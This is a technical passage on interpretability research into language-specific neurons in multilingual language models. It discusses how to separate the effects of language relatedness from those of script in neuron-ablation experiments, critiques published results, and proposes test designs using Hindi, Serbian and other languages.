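*CorIL* (2025), a collection of translated text in Indian languages, describes Hindi and Urdu as Indo-Aryan languages written in different scripts, Hindi in Devanagari and Urdu in a Perso-Arabic script. French and Vietnamese both use Latin letters but have no known common ancestor.

The measure compares the damage each language suffers from losing the other's neurons with the damage it suffers from losing its own:

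$$t(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{M(i,j)}{M(j,j)} + \frac{M(j,i)}{M(i,i)}\right)$$

The value is 0 when ablating either language's neurons does no damage to the other language, and 1 when, on average, ablating the other language's neurons does as much damage as ablating its own. Both parts of each fraction are measured on the same text, so $M$ can be the loss per token or per sentence without changing the result. The neuron sets should be about equal in size, and it is best to subtract the damage from matched random controls first. The measure is unreliable for a language with a very small diagonal entry, which for LAPE usually rules out English.

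In the invented table, being related adds 0.45 to the off-diagonal damage when two languages share a script (0.60 − 0.15) and 0.40 when they don't (0.45 − 0.05). Sharing a script adds only 0.15 for related languages and 0.10 for unrelated ones, so relatedness would be the main cause of the damage here. If sharing a script added much more for related languages than for unrelated ones, identical spellings would be a likely reason, since many Spanish and Portuguese words consist of the same tokens.

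The same calculation works on Tang and colleagues' GPT-4 scores for LLaMA-2 70B, which cover 15 pairs of languages.

| Type of pair | Pairs | Average $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| Related, same script (French and Spanish) | 1 | 0.89 |
| Unrelated, same script | 5 | 0.58 |
| Unrelated, partly shared script (Chinese and Japanese) | 1 | 0.57 |
| Unrelated, different scripts | 8 | 0.28 |

Script seems to matter a good deal. Among unrelated languages, ablation for one language harms the other about twice as much when both use Latin letters as when their scripts differ. Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters, score close to the Latin-script pairs. But the scores are noisy, and the model tends to answer Vietnamese and Indonesian questions in another language, presumably English, which could account for some of the similarity between the Latin-script languages. Tang and colleagues' list has no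 related pair with different scripts, so we can't tell from it how much of the 0.89 for French and Spanish depends on their common alphabet.

Mondal and colleagues' second list, English and nine South Asian languages, lacks a different kind of pair, unrelated languages that share a script. It includes related languages that share a script (Hindi and Marathi, both written in Devanagari), related languages that don't (Hindi and Urdu), and unrelated languages that don't (Hindi and Tamil).

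Related languages with different scripts are the hardest pairs to find. Besides Hindi and Urdu, researchers could use Polish and Russian, Maltese and Arabic, or Hebrew and Arabic. *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages* (2025) found that Arabic shares more neurons with Hebrew than with Swahili in Llama 3. Neither pair shares a script, so a shared script can't explain the difference.

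*Pretrained Multilingual Transformers Reveal Quantitative Distance Between Human Languages* (2026) also suggests that relatedness matters more than script. It derives distances between languages from a multilingual model. Urdu is closer to Hindi (1.27) than to Persian (1.49), although it shares a script with Persian, and Serbian in Cyrillic is closer to Croatian in Latin letters (1.02) than to Russian in Cyrillic (1.19). Script still seems to have some effect, because Serbian is exactly as far from Slovenian as from Russian, and one would expect Slovenian to be closer.

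One language pair for each combination is too few, even if the test text has many sentences. The paper describes Hindi and Urdu as essentially the same language, but Spanish and Portuguese are clearly separate languages, so comparing these two pairs could make the effect of script look smaller than it is. Testing four or five pairs of each type would show how much the results vary between pairs.

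The unrelated pairs with different scripts also need some variety, because removing one language's components may still noticeably damage the other language. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) looked for attention heads (units of the attention block) that control whether a model writes a language in its own script or in Latin letters. The heads found using Hindi largely matched those found using Arabic, and the Arabic ones could also switch the script of Russian output. Languages with different non-Latin scripts may therefore share components that neither shares with Finnish, which uses Latin letters. Adding a pair such as Thai and Korean would help to detect this.

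A smaller version of the design disables only one language's neurons. If those are the Croatian neurons, researchers could test Croatian itself, Slovenian (related, same script), Bulgarian (related, different script), Finnish (unrelated, same script) and Thai (unrelated, different script). This takes ten measurements, because each language is tested with and without the neurons disabled. The same neurons are disabled for every language, so the size of the set can't explain differences between the languages, but comparing them requires parallel text and the loss per sentence.

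### Borrowed words and unequal training data

Unrelated languages can also share vocabulary. Vietnamese borrowed words such as *cà phê* (coffee) and *ga* (station, from *gare*) from French. If the French neurons help the model predict these words, disabling those neurons makes its predictions of Vietnamese text worse, even if the neurons don't help with the rest of the language.

Because the loss is an average over tokens, researchers can check this by scoring loanwords separately. Suppose loanwords make up 5% of the Vietnamese tokens, and disabling the French neurons raises the loss by 1.00 nat on those tokens and by 0.02 nats on the others. The matrix entry would be 0.05 × 1.00 + 0.95 × 0.02, or about 0.07 nats, and loanwords would account for over 70% of it.

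Borrowing doesn't always lead to damage. Vietnamese has taken a large part of its vocabulary from Chinese, yet the pair has the lowest $t$ of all 15 in Tang and colleagues' scores, 0.13. Borrowed words may have little effect on these neurons when the two languages write them in different scripts, but one pair with noisy scores can't establish that.

In *A Computational Approach to Language Contact*, Basirat, Namazifard and Baradaran Hemmati (2026) gave ParsBERT, a model trained only on Persian, the same 1,000 sentences in eight other languages. They then applied LAPE to the units of its internal representations. LAPE assigned no units to English, French, German or Turkish, a few to Arabic, Hindi and Russian, and by far the most to Japanese.

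They conclude that contact leads to overlap spread over many units, while strong differences in script and structure lead to language-specific units. The amount of contact alone doesn't explain the results well. Turkish has been in close contact with Persian for nearly a thousand years and German has had hardly any, yet neither has a unit of its own. Descent doesn't explain them well either, since English, French, German, Russian and Hindi all belong to the same family as Persian. The Hindi results can't separate the two explanations, because Hindi is fairly closely related to Persian and has also had centuries of Persian influence.

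The choice of languages may explain more, because the four languages without any units are the four that use Latin letters. A unit that responds to Latin letters would be active on all four, so its entropy would be too high for LAPE to select it. If French had been the only Latin-script language in the study, LAPE might have found French units. Basirat and colleagues didn't ablate anything, so their results describe which units are active but not how removing them would affect the model.

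Training data is another possible cause of overlap. In Llama 3.1 8B, Gurgurov and colleagues' neuron sets range from 61 for English to 1,492 for Tibetan. Chinese, Hindi and Tibetan have large sets that barely overlap with those of Latin-script languages, and they suggest that complex writing systems require dedicated neurons. But Maltese (617) and Turkish (476) use Latin letters and have larger sets than Arabic (400) or Russian (394). Hindi also has no close relative in the list. Adding Urdu and Marathi would show whether its neurons are specific to Hindi or shared with closely related languages.

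A model trained on much more Dutch than Afrikaans may process Afrikaans partly with components it learned from Dutch. Disabling the Dutch neurons would then harm Afrikaans more than disabling the Afrikaans neurons harms Dutch. The overlap counts predict the opposite, so both entries are worth measuring.

Languages with little training data can also resemble one another because the model handles them badly. Rahmanisa and colleagues were surprised to find shared neurons among Quechua, Haitian Creole and Swahili, which come from different families. *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages* suggests that models activate neurons more often for such languages because they are harder to process. A neuron that responds to any unfamiliar text would look like a link between Quechua and Swahili. To control for this, researchers can match language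 pairs by the intact model's loss per sentence and include unrelated pairs in which both languages have little data. If ablating the parts of the model identified for Quechua harms Swahili, and vice versa, as much as the same test does for two related languages with equally little data, relatedness probably doesn't explain the damage.

### Blocks and families

The order of the languages doesn't affect any entry in a matrix, but it affects what a reader notices. In alphabetical order, Danish and Swedish can be far apart, and the damage between them looks like two isolated errors. Putting relatives next to each other gathers this damage into square blocks along the diagonal, as in this invented matrix (in nats):

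| Neurons disabled | Swedish text | Danish text | Spanish text | Portuguese text | Thai text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish | **1.10** | **0.95** | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Danish | **0.90** | **1.05** | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Spanish | 0.06 | 0.05 | **1.20** | **0.70** | 0.02 |
| Portuguese | 0.05 | 0.06 | **0.75** | **1.15** | 0.03 |
| Thai | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | **1.40** |

Every row and every column is dominant, so the matrix passes both usual tests for language specificity. But disabling the Swedish neurons harms Danish almost as much as Swedish, so calling them specific to Swedish without mentioning this would be misleading.

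Researchers can also use hierarchical clustering to order the languages. It starts with each language in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. With $1 - t(i,j)$ as the distance, it would first merge Swedish and Danish (0.14), then Spanish and Portuguese (0.38). The remaining distances are all above 0.9, so further merges would mean little.

Clustering always produces groups, even from noise. Fixing the families before looking at the results is safer, followed by a test of whether damage is greater within them than expected by chance. For example, eight languages that form four related pairs can be divided into pairs in 105 ways. If the true pairing has the highest total $t$ of all 105, the p-value is 1/105, or about 0.01. This result shows that the pairing matters, but if related languages also share scripts, the test can't separate the effect of relatedness from that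 of script.

A set of components is specific to a language family if disabling it damages all the tested members of the family and does little harm to other languages. A good test includes a member that was not used to choose the components. For example, if researchers choose neurons that fire on Swedish and Danish, disabling them should also harm Norwegian. Testing German and Dutch would then show whether the neurons serve the Scandinavian languages or Germanic languages in general. Finnish is a useful comparison from outside the family because it uses the same alphabet and has many Swedish loanwords. Yiddish would be a good addition when testing a claim about all Germanic languages, since it is written in Hebrew letters.

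Ablation damage may decline gradually from close to distant relatives of a language, without a sharp boundary. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* found more overlap between English and French than between either and Chinese, and describes language-specific effects as adjustments to a largely shared system. If the decline is gradual, reporting the damage at each distance is more accurate than naming a single family.

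A model can have both neurons for a language family and neurons for a single language, and researchers can test the two kinds separately. By Gurgurov and colleagues' count, 290 of the 420 Swedish neurons are shared with Danish and 130 are not. One could disable the 130, then random groups of 130 from the shared neurons, and measure the loss on both languages each time. If disabling the unshared neurons harms only Swedish and disabling the shared ones harms both languages, the model has neurons of each kind. Some of the 130 may still be shared with Norwegian, so researchers should repeat the comparison with every close relative of Swedish. Keeping only the neurons chosen by more than one selection method could narrow the set further, because *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* found that neurons chosen by both LAPE and its own single-language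 rule were more selective than those chosen by only one.

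## Telling script apart from language

A neuron that responds to Devanagari letters will look like a Hindi neuron in any matrix where Hindi is the only language that uses them. The controls described so far won't reveal the mistake, because they compare languages, and every comparison between Hindi and another language also changes the script.

Disabling such a neuron can do real damage. Let $D$ be the set of tokens in the model's vocabulary that consist of Devanagari letters, and let $P(D)$ be the total probability the model gives them at some point in a text. The loss on a Hindi token $x$ splits exactly into two parts:

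$$-\ln p(x) = -\ln P(D) - \ln p(x \mid D)$$

The first part depends on how strongly the model expects Devanagari, and the second on how well it chooses among Devanagari tokens. Suppose the intact model gives Devanagari a probability $P(D)$ of 0.95 and the right token a fifth of that, or 0.19. Disabling the script neurons lowers $P(D)$ to 0.40. The right token still gets a fifth of $P(D)$, now 0.08, so the loss rises by 0.87 nats. The model still chooses between Hindi words as well as before, yet the diagonal entry for Hindi is larger than the 0.55 nats for Spanish in the 15-language SAE matrix.

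The neurons are inactive on French or Thai text, so zeroing them changes nothing there, and the Hindi entry is the largest in both its row and its column. Zeroing random neurons does less damage, and in a permutation test the Hindi entry counts as evidence for the true labels. Testing on translations of the same sentences rules out differences in topic, but the Hindi translation is still written in Devanagari, so the test doesn't separate the language from its script.

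### Languages alone in their script

The table lists the languages in four published matrices that share their script with no other language in the same matrix.

| Matrix | Languages alone in their script |
|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues, 10 languages | Korean, Thai, Arabic |
| *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, 15 languages | Hindi, Korean, Thai |
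| Tang and colleagues, BLOOM, 6 languages | Chinese |
| Mondal and colleagues, South Asian list, 10 languages | English, Bengali, Punjabi, Urdu, Tamil, Telugu, Kannada, Malayalam |

A large diagonal entry for any of these languages could come from components for its script or for the language itself. In Mondal and colleagues' South Asian list, only Hindi and Marathi share a script, so the other eight of the ten rows have this problem. Japanese is a partial case because it shares many characters with Chinese but also uses kana, two syllabaries that no other language in these lists uses.

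SAE-LAPE makes the problem worse by discarding features that are active in several languages. It would discard a feature for Cyrillic letters, which would be active on both Russian and Bulgarian, but count the equivalent feature for Korean letters as specific to Korean. This may be one reason the Korean row is so much stronger than the Russian row in Llama 3.2 1B.

Rows for languages written in the Latin alphabet are better evidence. Eight of the 15 languages use it, so a detector for that alphabet can't explain why suppressing the Italian features harmed Italian far more than any other language. A detector for particular letters could still mislead, though. Vietnamese puts accents on its vowels in combinations that no other language in the list uses, so a neuron that responds to those combinations would look like a Vietnamese neuron.

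### Chinese and Japanese

The first ablation matrices showed possible effects of script. Chinese and Japanese are unrelated, but about a quarter of the neurons Tang and colleagues found for them were in both sets, and disabling either language's neurons harmed the model's performance in the other. Tang and colleagues suggest that the languages' shared characters are the likely cause.

Shared vocabulary is another possible cause, since Japanese has borrowed thousands of Chinese words and usually writes them in Chinese characters. Scoring Japanese tokens in Chinese characters separately from those in kana would help to distinguish the two explanations. If disabling the Chinese neurons harms predictions only for tokens in Chinese characters, the cause could be either shared script or shared vocabulary. If it also harms predictions for tokens in kana, the neurons do something for Japanese that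 the shared characters can't directly explain. Rewriting the borrowed words in kana would then show whether disabling the neurons still harms predictions for those words when the characters are absent.

In its answer about Mount Everest, LLaMA-2 70B with its Simplified Chinese neurons disabled began with the same sentence as the intact model, word for word, but in Traditional characters. China introduced Simplified characters in the 1950s, and Taiwan and Hong Kong still use the Traditional ones. The damaged model then gave the same sentence in English. When it next wrote the mountain's name, it replaced two of the five characters with the Latin letters "my" and "ma".

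The first sentence is what we would expect if the neurons help the model write Simplified characters. If the model had lost its ability to write Chinese, it should have had trouble with the words and grammar too. But this is a single answer, and the switch to English suggests that the neurons affect more than the choice of character set. To test this, researchers could convert the Chinese test text to Traditional characters and add it to the matrix as another column. If the damage is much smaller there, the neurons are largely specific to Simplified characters.

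### Selecting neurons again on romanized text

Verma and colleagues tested the script explanation by changing the script but not the language. They took translated sentences from FLORES+ in 11 languages, nine of which don't use Latin letters, and converted them to Latin letters with a standard transliteration program. One romanized version kept accents and other marks, and another dropped them. They ran LAPE separately on the original text and on each romanized version, and did the same for SAE features.

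A neuron used for Hindi in any script should appear in the Hindi set whichever script is used, but few neurons did. The Jaccard index between the native and romanized sets was typically below 0.3, and averaged about 0.11 in Llama 3.2 1B and 0.25 in Llama 3 8B. The romanized sets had almost no overlap with the English sets, so the models don't seem to process romanized Hindi as a kind of English. The two romanized versions also had limited overlap with each other, which suggests that accent marks alone can change which neurons LAPE selects.

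Verma and colleagues describe the native and romanized sets as nearly disjoint. This is somewhat too strong, because the Jaccard index is lower than the share of neurons that the sets have in common. For two sets of equal size with an index of $J$, the share of each set that is also in the other is

$$s = \frac{2J}{1+J}$$

An index of 0.25 therefore means that 40% of the neurons are the same, and an index of 0.11 means that about 20% are. Two random sets of 200 from the roughly 131,000 neurons in Llama 3.2 1B would share only 0.3 neurons on average. So most of the neurons change with the script, but a sizeable minority do not.

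Perfect overlap is also an unrealistic standard. LAPE compares each neuron's firing rates across languages, and romanizing the other languages changes that comparison. A neuron could fire on Hindi exactly as before but fall outside the lowest 1% of scores because other neurons now score lower. Spanish text hardly changes when romanized, so its loss of overlap shows roughly how large this effect is. Spanish had the highest overlap of any language, so most of the loss for the others probably comes from rewriting their text.

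Shuffling the words within each sentence keeps the script and the words but destroys the grammar. The native and shuffled sets had an overlap index of about 0.60, which means they shared about 75% of their neurons. The index was often above 0.7 for Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Korean and the Cyrillic languages. The neurons evidently don't depend much on word order, but they could still respond to words as well as letters. A neuron that recognises common Hindi words would stay in the set after shuffling, and it could drop out after romanization, which changes how the tokenizer splits every word. Together, the two experiments show that written form matters, but not whether the neurons respond to Devanagari in general or to Hindi words spelled in Devanagari.

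To check whether the models simply don't understand romanized text, Verma and colleagues had them translate it into English. They scored the translations for similarity in meaning to a reference translation (higher is better). The table shows the scores for Llama 3 8B.

| Language | Original script | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Bulgarian | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Hindi | 0.72 | 0.42 |
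| Chinese | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| Urdu | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| Japanese | 0.67 | 0.14 |

They conclude that the model understands romanized text but still processes it with different neurons. This is convincing for Russian and Bulgarian. For Japanese and Urdu, the model seems to understand very little of the romanized text, so a low overlap may only mean that it has no neurons for such text. The quality of the romanization may be part of the reason. Written Urdu usually leaves out short vowels, for example, and a letter-by-letter conversion can't restore them.

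The neurons that appear in both the native and romanized sets may be the best candidates for neurons tied to a language rather than to its script. Verma and colleagues tested how well each neuron's average activation predicts properties of a language, such as its family, grammar and sounds. Neurons in both sets predicted these properties better than neurons in only one. With so few languages, some neurons will predict a property well by chance, but the same pattern appeared in Llama and Gemma models and in both neurons and SAE features.

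### The ablations and their baseline

Verma and colleagues then divided the native sets into "shared" neurons, which also appear in the romanized set, and "native-only" neurons, which do not. They disabled each group in English and Hindi by replacing its activations with averages from the other language. The table shows perplexity after the ablation divided by perplexity before it, so 1.00 means no change.

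| Model | Neurons replaced | English text | Hindi text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Shared | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Native-only | 1.50 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3 8B | Shared | 0.95 | 1.06 |
| Llama 3 8B | Native-only | 0.82 | 7.74 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Shared | 0.90 | 2.23 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Native-only | 5.21 | 0.68 |

In the two Llama models, replacing random sets of neurons of the same size left perplexity between 0.95 and 1.00 times its original value. Replacing the shared neurons had a similarly small effect, while replacing the native-only ones had large effects. This looks like good evidence that the neurons these models depend on are tied to script. In Gemma 2 2B, however, replacing the shared Hindi neurons more than doubled perplexity on Hindi, and replacing the native-only ones lowered it.

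The lower values are hard to explain. In Llama 3.2 1B, replacing the native-only Hindi neurons with English averages cut perplexity on Hindi by more than two thirds, a drop in loss of 1.16 nats. Verma and colleagues attribute this to the model switching to English, which is easier for it to predict. But according to their appendix, they measured perplexity on the first 100 FLORES+ examples in each language. If so, the Hindi text was the same before and after the ablation, and a switch to English can't explain the drop. The switch would make the model give less probability to Devanagari tokens, so $P(D)$ would fall and the loss on Hindi text would rise.

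The explanation would work if Verma and colleagues had scored the text that the model generated, since fluent English would then replace harder Hindi. But the ratios would then compare different texts and would not measure damage to Hindi. They also use language switching to explain the opposite result in Llama 3 8B, where perplexity rose to 7.74 times its original value, and mention that some of the output switched to other languages, such as Bengali.

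The perplexities of the intact models suggest a problem with the measurements. Verma and colleagues report the change in perplexity as well as the ratio, and the two together give a rough baseline:

$$\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{intact}} \approx \frac{\Delta\mathrm{PPL}}{\text{ratio} - 1}$$

Replacing the native-only English neurons in Llama 3.2 1B raised perplexity by 1,177, to 1.498 times its original value, so the intact model had a perplexity of roughly 2,360 on English. The other English results for this model imply almost the same figure. The Hindi results imply values from about 1,100 to 2,800, because an average of ratios is not the same as a ratio of averages. The 15-language SAE study tested the same model on sentences from the same collection, and its highest baseline perplexity was 61.5.

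Something in the set-up seems to have made the intact model predict very badly. For example, the calculation may have included padding tokens or left out the special token that should come at the start of a text. An ablation could then lower perplexity by partly offsetting that fault. Both the 0.31 and the 7.74 need to be measured again with a normal baseline before anyone uses them as evidence about script. A difference can be consistent across the 100 examples, and so have a small p-value, even if the perplexities don't measure the right thing.

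Verma and colleagues also zeroed neurons that LAPE selected on both normal and shuffled text. In Llama 3.2 1B, perplexity rose to 2.79 times its original value on Hindi and 1.22 times on Chinese. In Llama 3 8B, it rose to 4.35 times on Hindi and 1.24 times on Chinese, but fell by 7% on English and 4% on French. In Gemma 2 2B, even the random controls had drastic effects. Zeroing one set of random neurons cut perplexity on Chinese to 0.15 times its original value, and zeroing another more than tripled it. Because these controls were so unstable, we can learn little about the selected neurons by comparing them with the controls.

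From these two experiments, Verma and colleagues conclude that models depend most on neurons that don't change with the surface form of the text. The romanization results for Llama suggest the opposite, since the native-only neurons had the larger effects. Verma and colleagues acknowledge this in the appendix, where they conclude that neurons tied to script matter most.

The number of neurons in each group could explain both results. If the Hindi sets in Llama 3.2 1B have the average overlap, the native-only group has about four times as many neurons as the shared group. For shuffling, where the overlap is 0.60, the neurons selected on both kinds of text outnumber the others three to one. In both cases, the larger group had the larger effect. Disabling equal numbers of neurons from each group would show whether group size is the reason.

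The damaged models' text is easier to interpret. After the zeroing, Llama 3.2 1B often mixed scripts inside a single Hindi word. One answer spelled the word for "tenants" as "किरायedarों", with Latin letters in the middle that give roughly the right sounds. The model produced the correct Hindi word and ending but switched scripts partway through. Gemma 2 2B made similar mistakes in Hindi and Chinese, sometimes with Cyrillic, Arabic or Thai letters. Verma and colleagues didn't see this mixing inside words after disabling random neurons or the neurons that LAPE selected only on unshuffled text.

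The same thing happened to the name of Mount Everest in LLaMA-2 70B. These examples suggest that at least some of the neurons help keep the output in one script. Others may help keep it in one language, because many of the Hindi answers switched to English altogether.

### One language in two scripts

Romanized Hindi is an awkward test case because the models have probably seen little Hindi spelled the way a transliteration program spells it. Serbian avoids this problem because its speakers write in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a program can convert one to the other without changing the words.

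*One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) compared the SAE features active on the same Serbian sentence in each script. The study used 30 sentences, each with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence, in five Gemma 3 models. Averaged over the models, the Jaccard index was 0.58 for the same sentence in the two scripts and 0.28 for unrelated sentences. Rewording a sentence in the same script gave 0.54, so changing the words altered the features slightly more than changing the script did. The gap between matching and unrelated sentences grew with model size. The smallest model scored 0.50 for matching sentences and about 0.42 for unrelated ones, while the largest scored 0.65 and 0.21.

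A larger study by the same researcher used 300 sentences from FLORES+ and added Russian, which made it possible to change the language while keeping Cyrillic letters. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, reports these averages over all layers of Gemma 3 27B:

| Sentences compared | What changes | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin letters | Script | 0.73 |
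| English original and paraphrase | Wording | 0.66 |
| Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | Language | 0.50 |

Even an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, which differ in script, language and wording, had an index of 0.57 in the best layer, compared with an average of 0.13 for unrelated sentences. In Llama 3.1 8B, the index for the two Serbian scripts was lower, at 0.48, but changing the script still had the smallest effect.

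These results may be compatible with those of Verma and colleagues, who looked only at the most selective neurons and features. Karne counted every feature active on a sentence, and most of those presumably have nothing to do with any particular language or script. In one middle layer of Gemma 3 27B, about 22 features are active on a typical sentence. With an index of 0.73, roughly 19 of them would stay the same when the script changes and three or four would be replaced. Those few could be the ones that LAPE picks out. A model can therefore share most of its features between two scripts and still have separate language-associated features for each.

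Both Serbian studies also record features only at the last token of a sentence. Most sentences end in a full stop, which is the same character in both scripts. A feature that responds to the Cyrillic letters of the current token would be inactive on the full stop, so it couldn't reduce the overlap. LAPE counts activity on every token, so it would detect such a feature. Repeating the comparison on the last letter before the full stop would be a harder test of whether the features ignore script.

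How often each script appears in the training data probably matters too. Karne cites an estimate that Latin letters account for about 70% of Serbian usage and Cyrillic for 30%, so both should be common in the data. Serbian in Latin letters also closely resembles Croatian, which gives the model more text to learn from. A model is probably more likely to learn the connection between two common ways of writing a language than between Hindi and a romanized form that rarely appears in its training data.

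Script still has some effect in Serbian, mainly in later layers. Karne selected features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and whose automatically generated labels described a topic, such as "Olympic athletes". At layer 16, these features were inactive on the Serbian version 21.3% of the time in Cyrillic and 20.8% in Latin letters. By layer 53 of 62, the rates were 34.6% in Cyrillic and 25.6% in Latin letters. Most LAPE neurons in Llama 3.1 8B are in the last quarter of the layers, so an analysis of them mostly covers the layers where script is likely to matter most.

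Neither Serbian study disabled any features. Verma and colleagues disabled neurons but did not report the effect on romanized text. None of the three studies therefore reports the most direct test, which is to disable the neurons for a language in one script and measure the damage to the same language in another.

### Columns that separate script from language

For such a test, the matrix must also include another language in the same script and the same language in a different script. For Hindi, these could be Marathi and romanized Hindi. A column for romanized Marathi is also useful because Hindi and Marathi are related. The table shows the results expected under each hypothesis about the disabled components.

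| The components respond to | Hindi, Devanagari | Hindi, Latin letters | Marathi, Devanagari | Marathi, Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devanagari letters | high | low | high | low |
| Hindi in any script | high | high | low | low |
| Hindi words as Devanagari spells them | high | low | fairly low | low |
| Hindi and its relatives in any script | high | high | high | high |

The entry for Marathi in the third row is only fairly low because the two languages spell many words identically. The last pattern would also appear if the model needed the components for text in general, so the matrix should still include an unrelated language such as Thai.

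Researchers should leave Marathi and romanized text out of the selection list when choosing the Hindi components, because the selection may otherwise discard the script detectors that the test is meant to find. They can then repeat the selection with Marathi included and see how much of the effect in the Hindi row remains.

Real results will probably fall between these patterns, because a set of several hundred neurons can contain more than one type. Suppose disabling the Hindi set raises the loss by 1.20 nats on Hindi in Devanagari, 0.30 on Hindi in Latin letters, 0.80 on Marathi in Devanagari and 0.10 on Marathi in Latin letters. Switching from Devanagari to Latin letters reduces the damage by 0.90 for Hindi and 0.70 for Marathi. Switching from Hindi to Marathi reduces it by 0.40 in Devanagari and 0.20 in Latin letters. The average reduction is 0.80 for script and 0.30 for language, so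 script would matter more. Dividing the set into shared and native-only neurons, as Verma and colleagues did, and disabling equal numbers of each would show whether different neurons cause the two effects.

A small entry for romanized Hindi is informative only if the model can read romanized Hindi. To check, researchers can select neurons on romanized text and add a row for them. If disabling those neurons raises the loss on romanized Hindi by 0.60 nats, the 0.30 nats from the Devanagari set is half as much, and the two scripts have a good deal in common. If the new row also shows little effect, the romanized Hindi column can't distinguish script from language. Romanized sentences written by people are better than the output of a transliteration program. Urdu is a more natural alternative, although its formal vocabulary differs from that of Hindi.

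Comparisons between scripts should use the loss per sentence, because the same sentence can take a different number of tokens in each. In Karne's larger study, a Serbian sentence averages 45 tokens in Cyrillic and 39.5 in Latin script.

Serbian is probably the best language for a first test, because both of its scripts are in everyday use. One could select neurons using Serbian text in Cyrillic, ablate them, and measure the damage to Serbian in Latin letters, to Russian, and to Kazakh, which is unrelated to Serbian but often written in Cyrillic. Damage to Russian and Kazakh but not to Serbian in Latin letters would mean that the neurons serve Cyrillic. Damage to Serbian in Latin letters but not to Russian or Kazakh would be much better evidence of Serbian neurons than the usual diagonal entry.

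For Korean or Thai, where no other major language uses the script, splitting the loss into its two parts is a useful substitute. It needs no new text, only the probabilities the model gives to every token before and after the ablation. If nearly all the damage to Korean comes from a fall in the total probability of Korean letters, the model may have lost the script or switched to another language. If the model also becomes much worse at choosing among tokens in Korean letters, losing a neuron that only raises the probability of those letters can't fully explain the damage.
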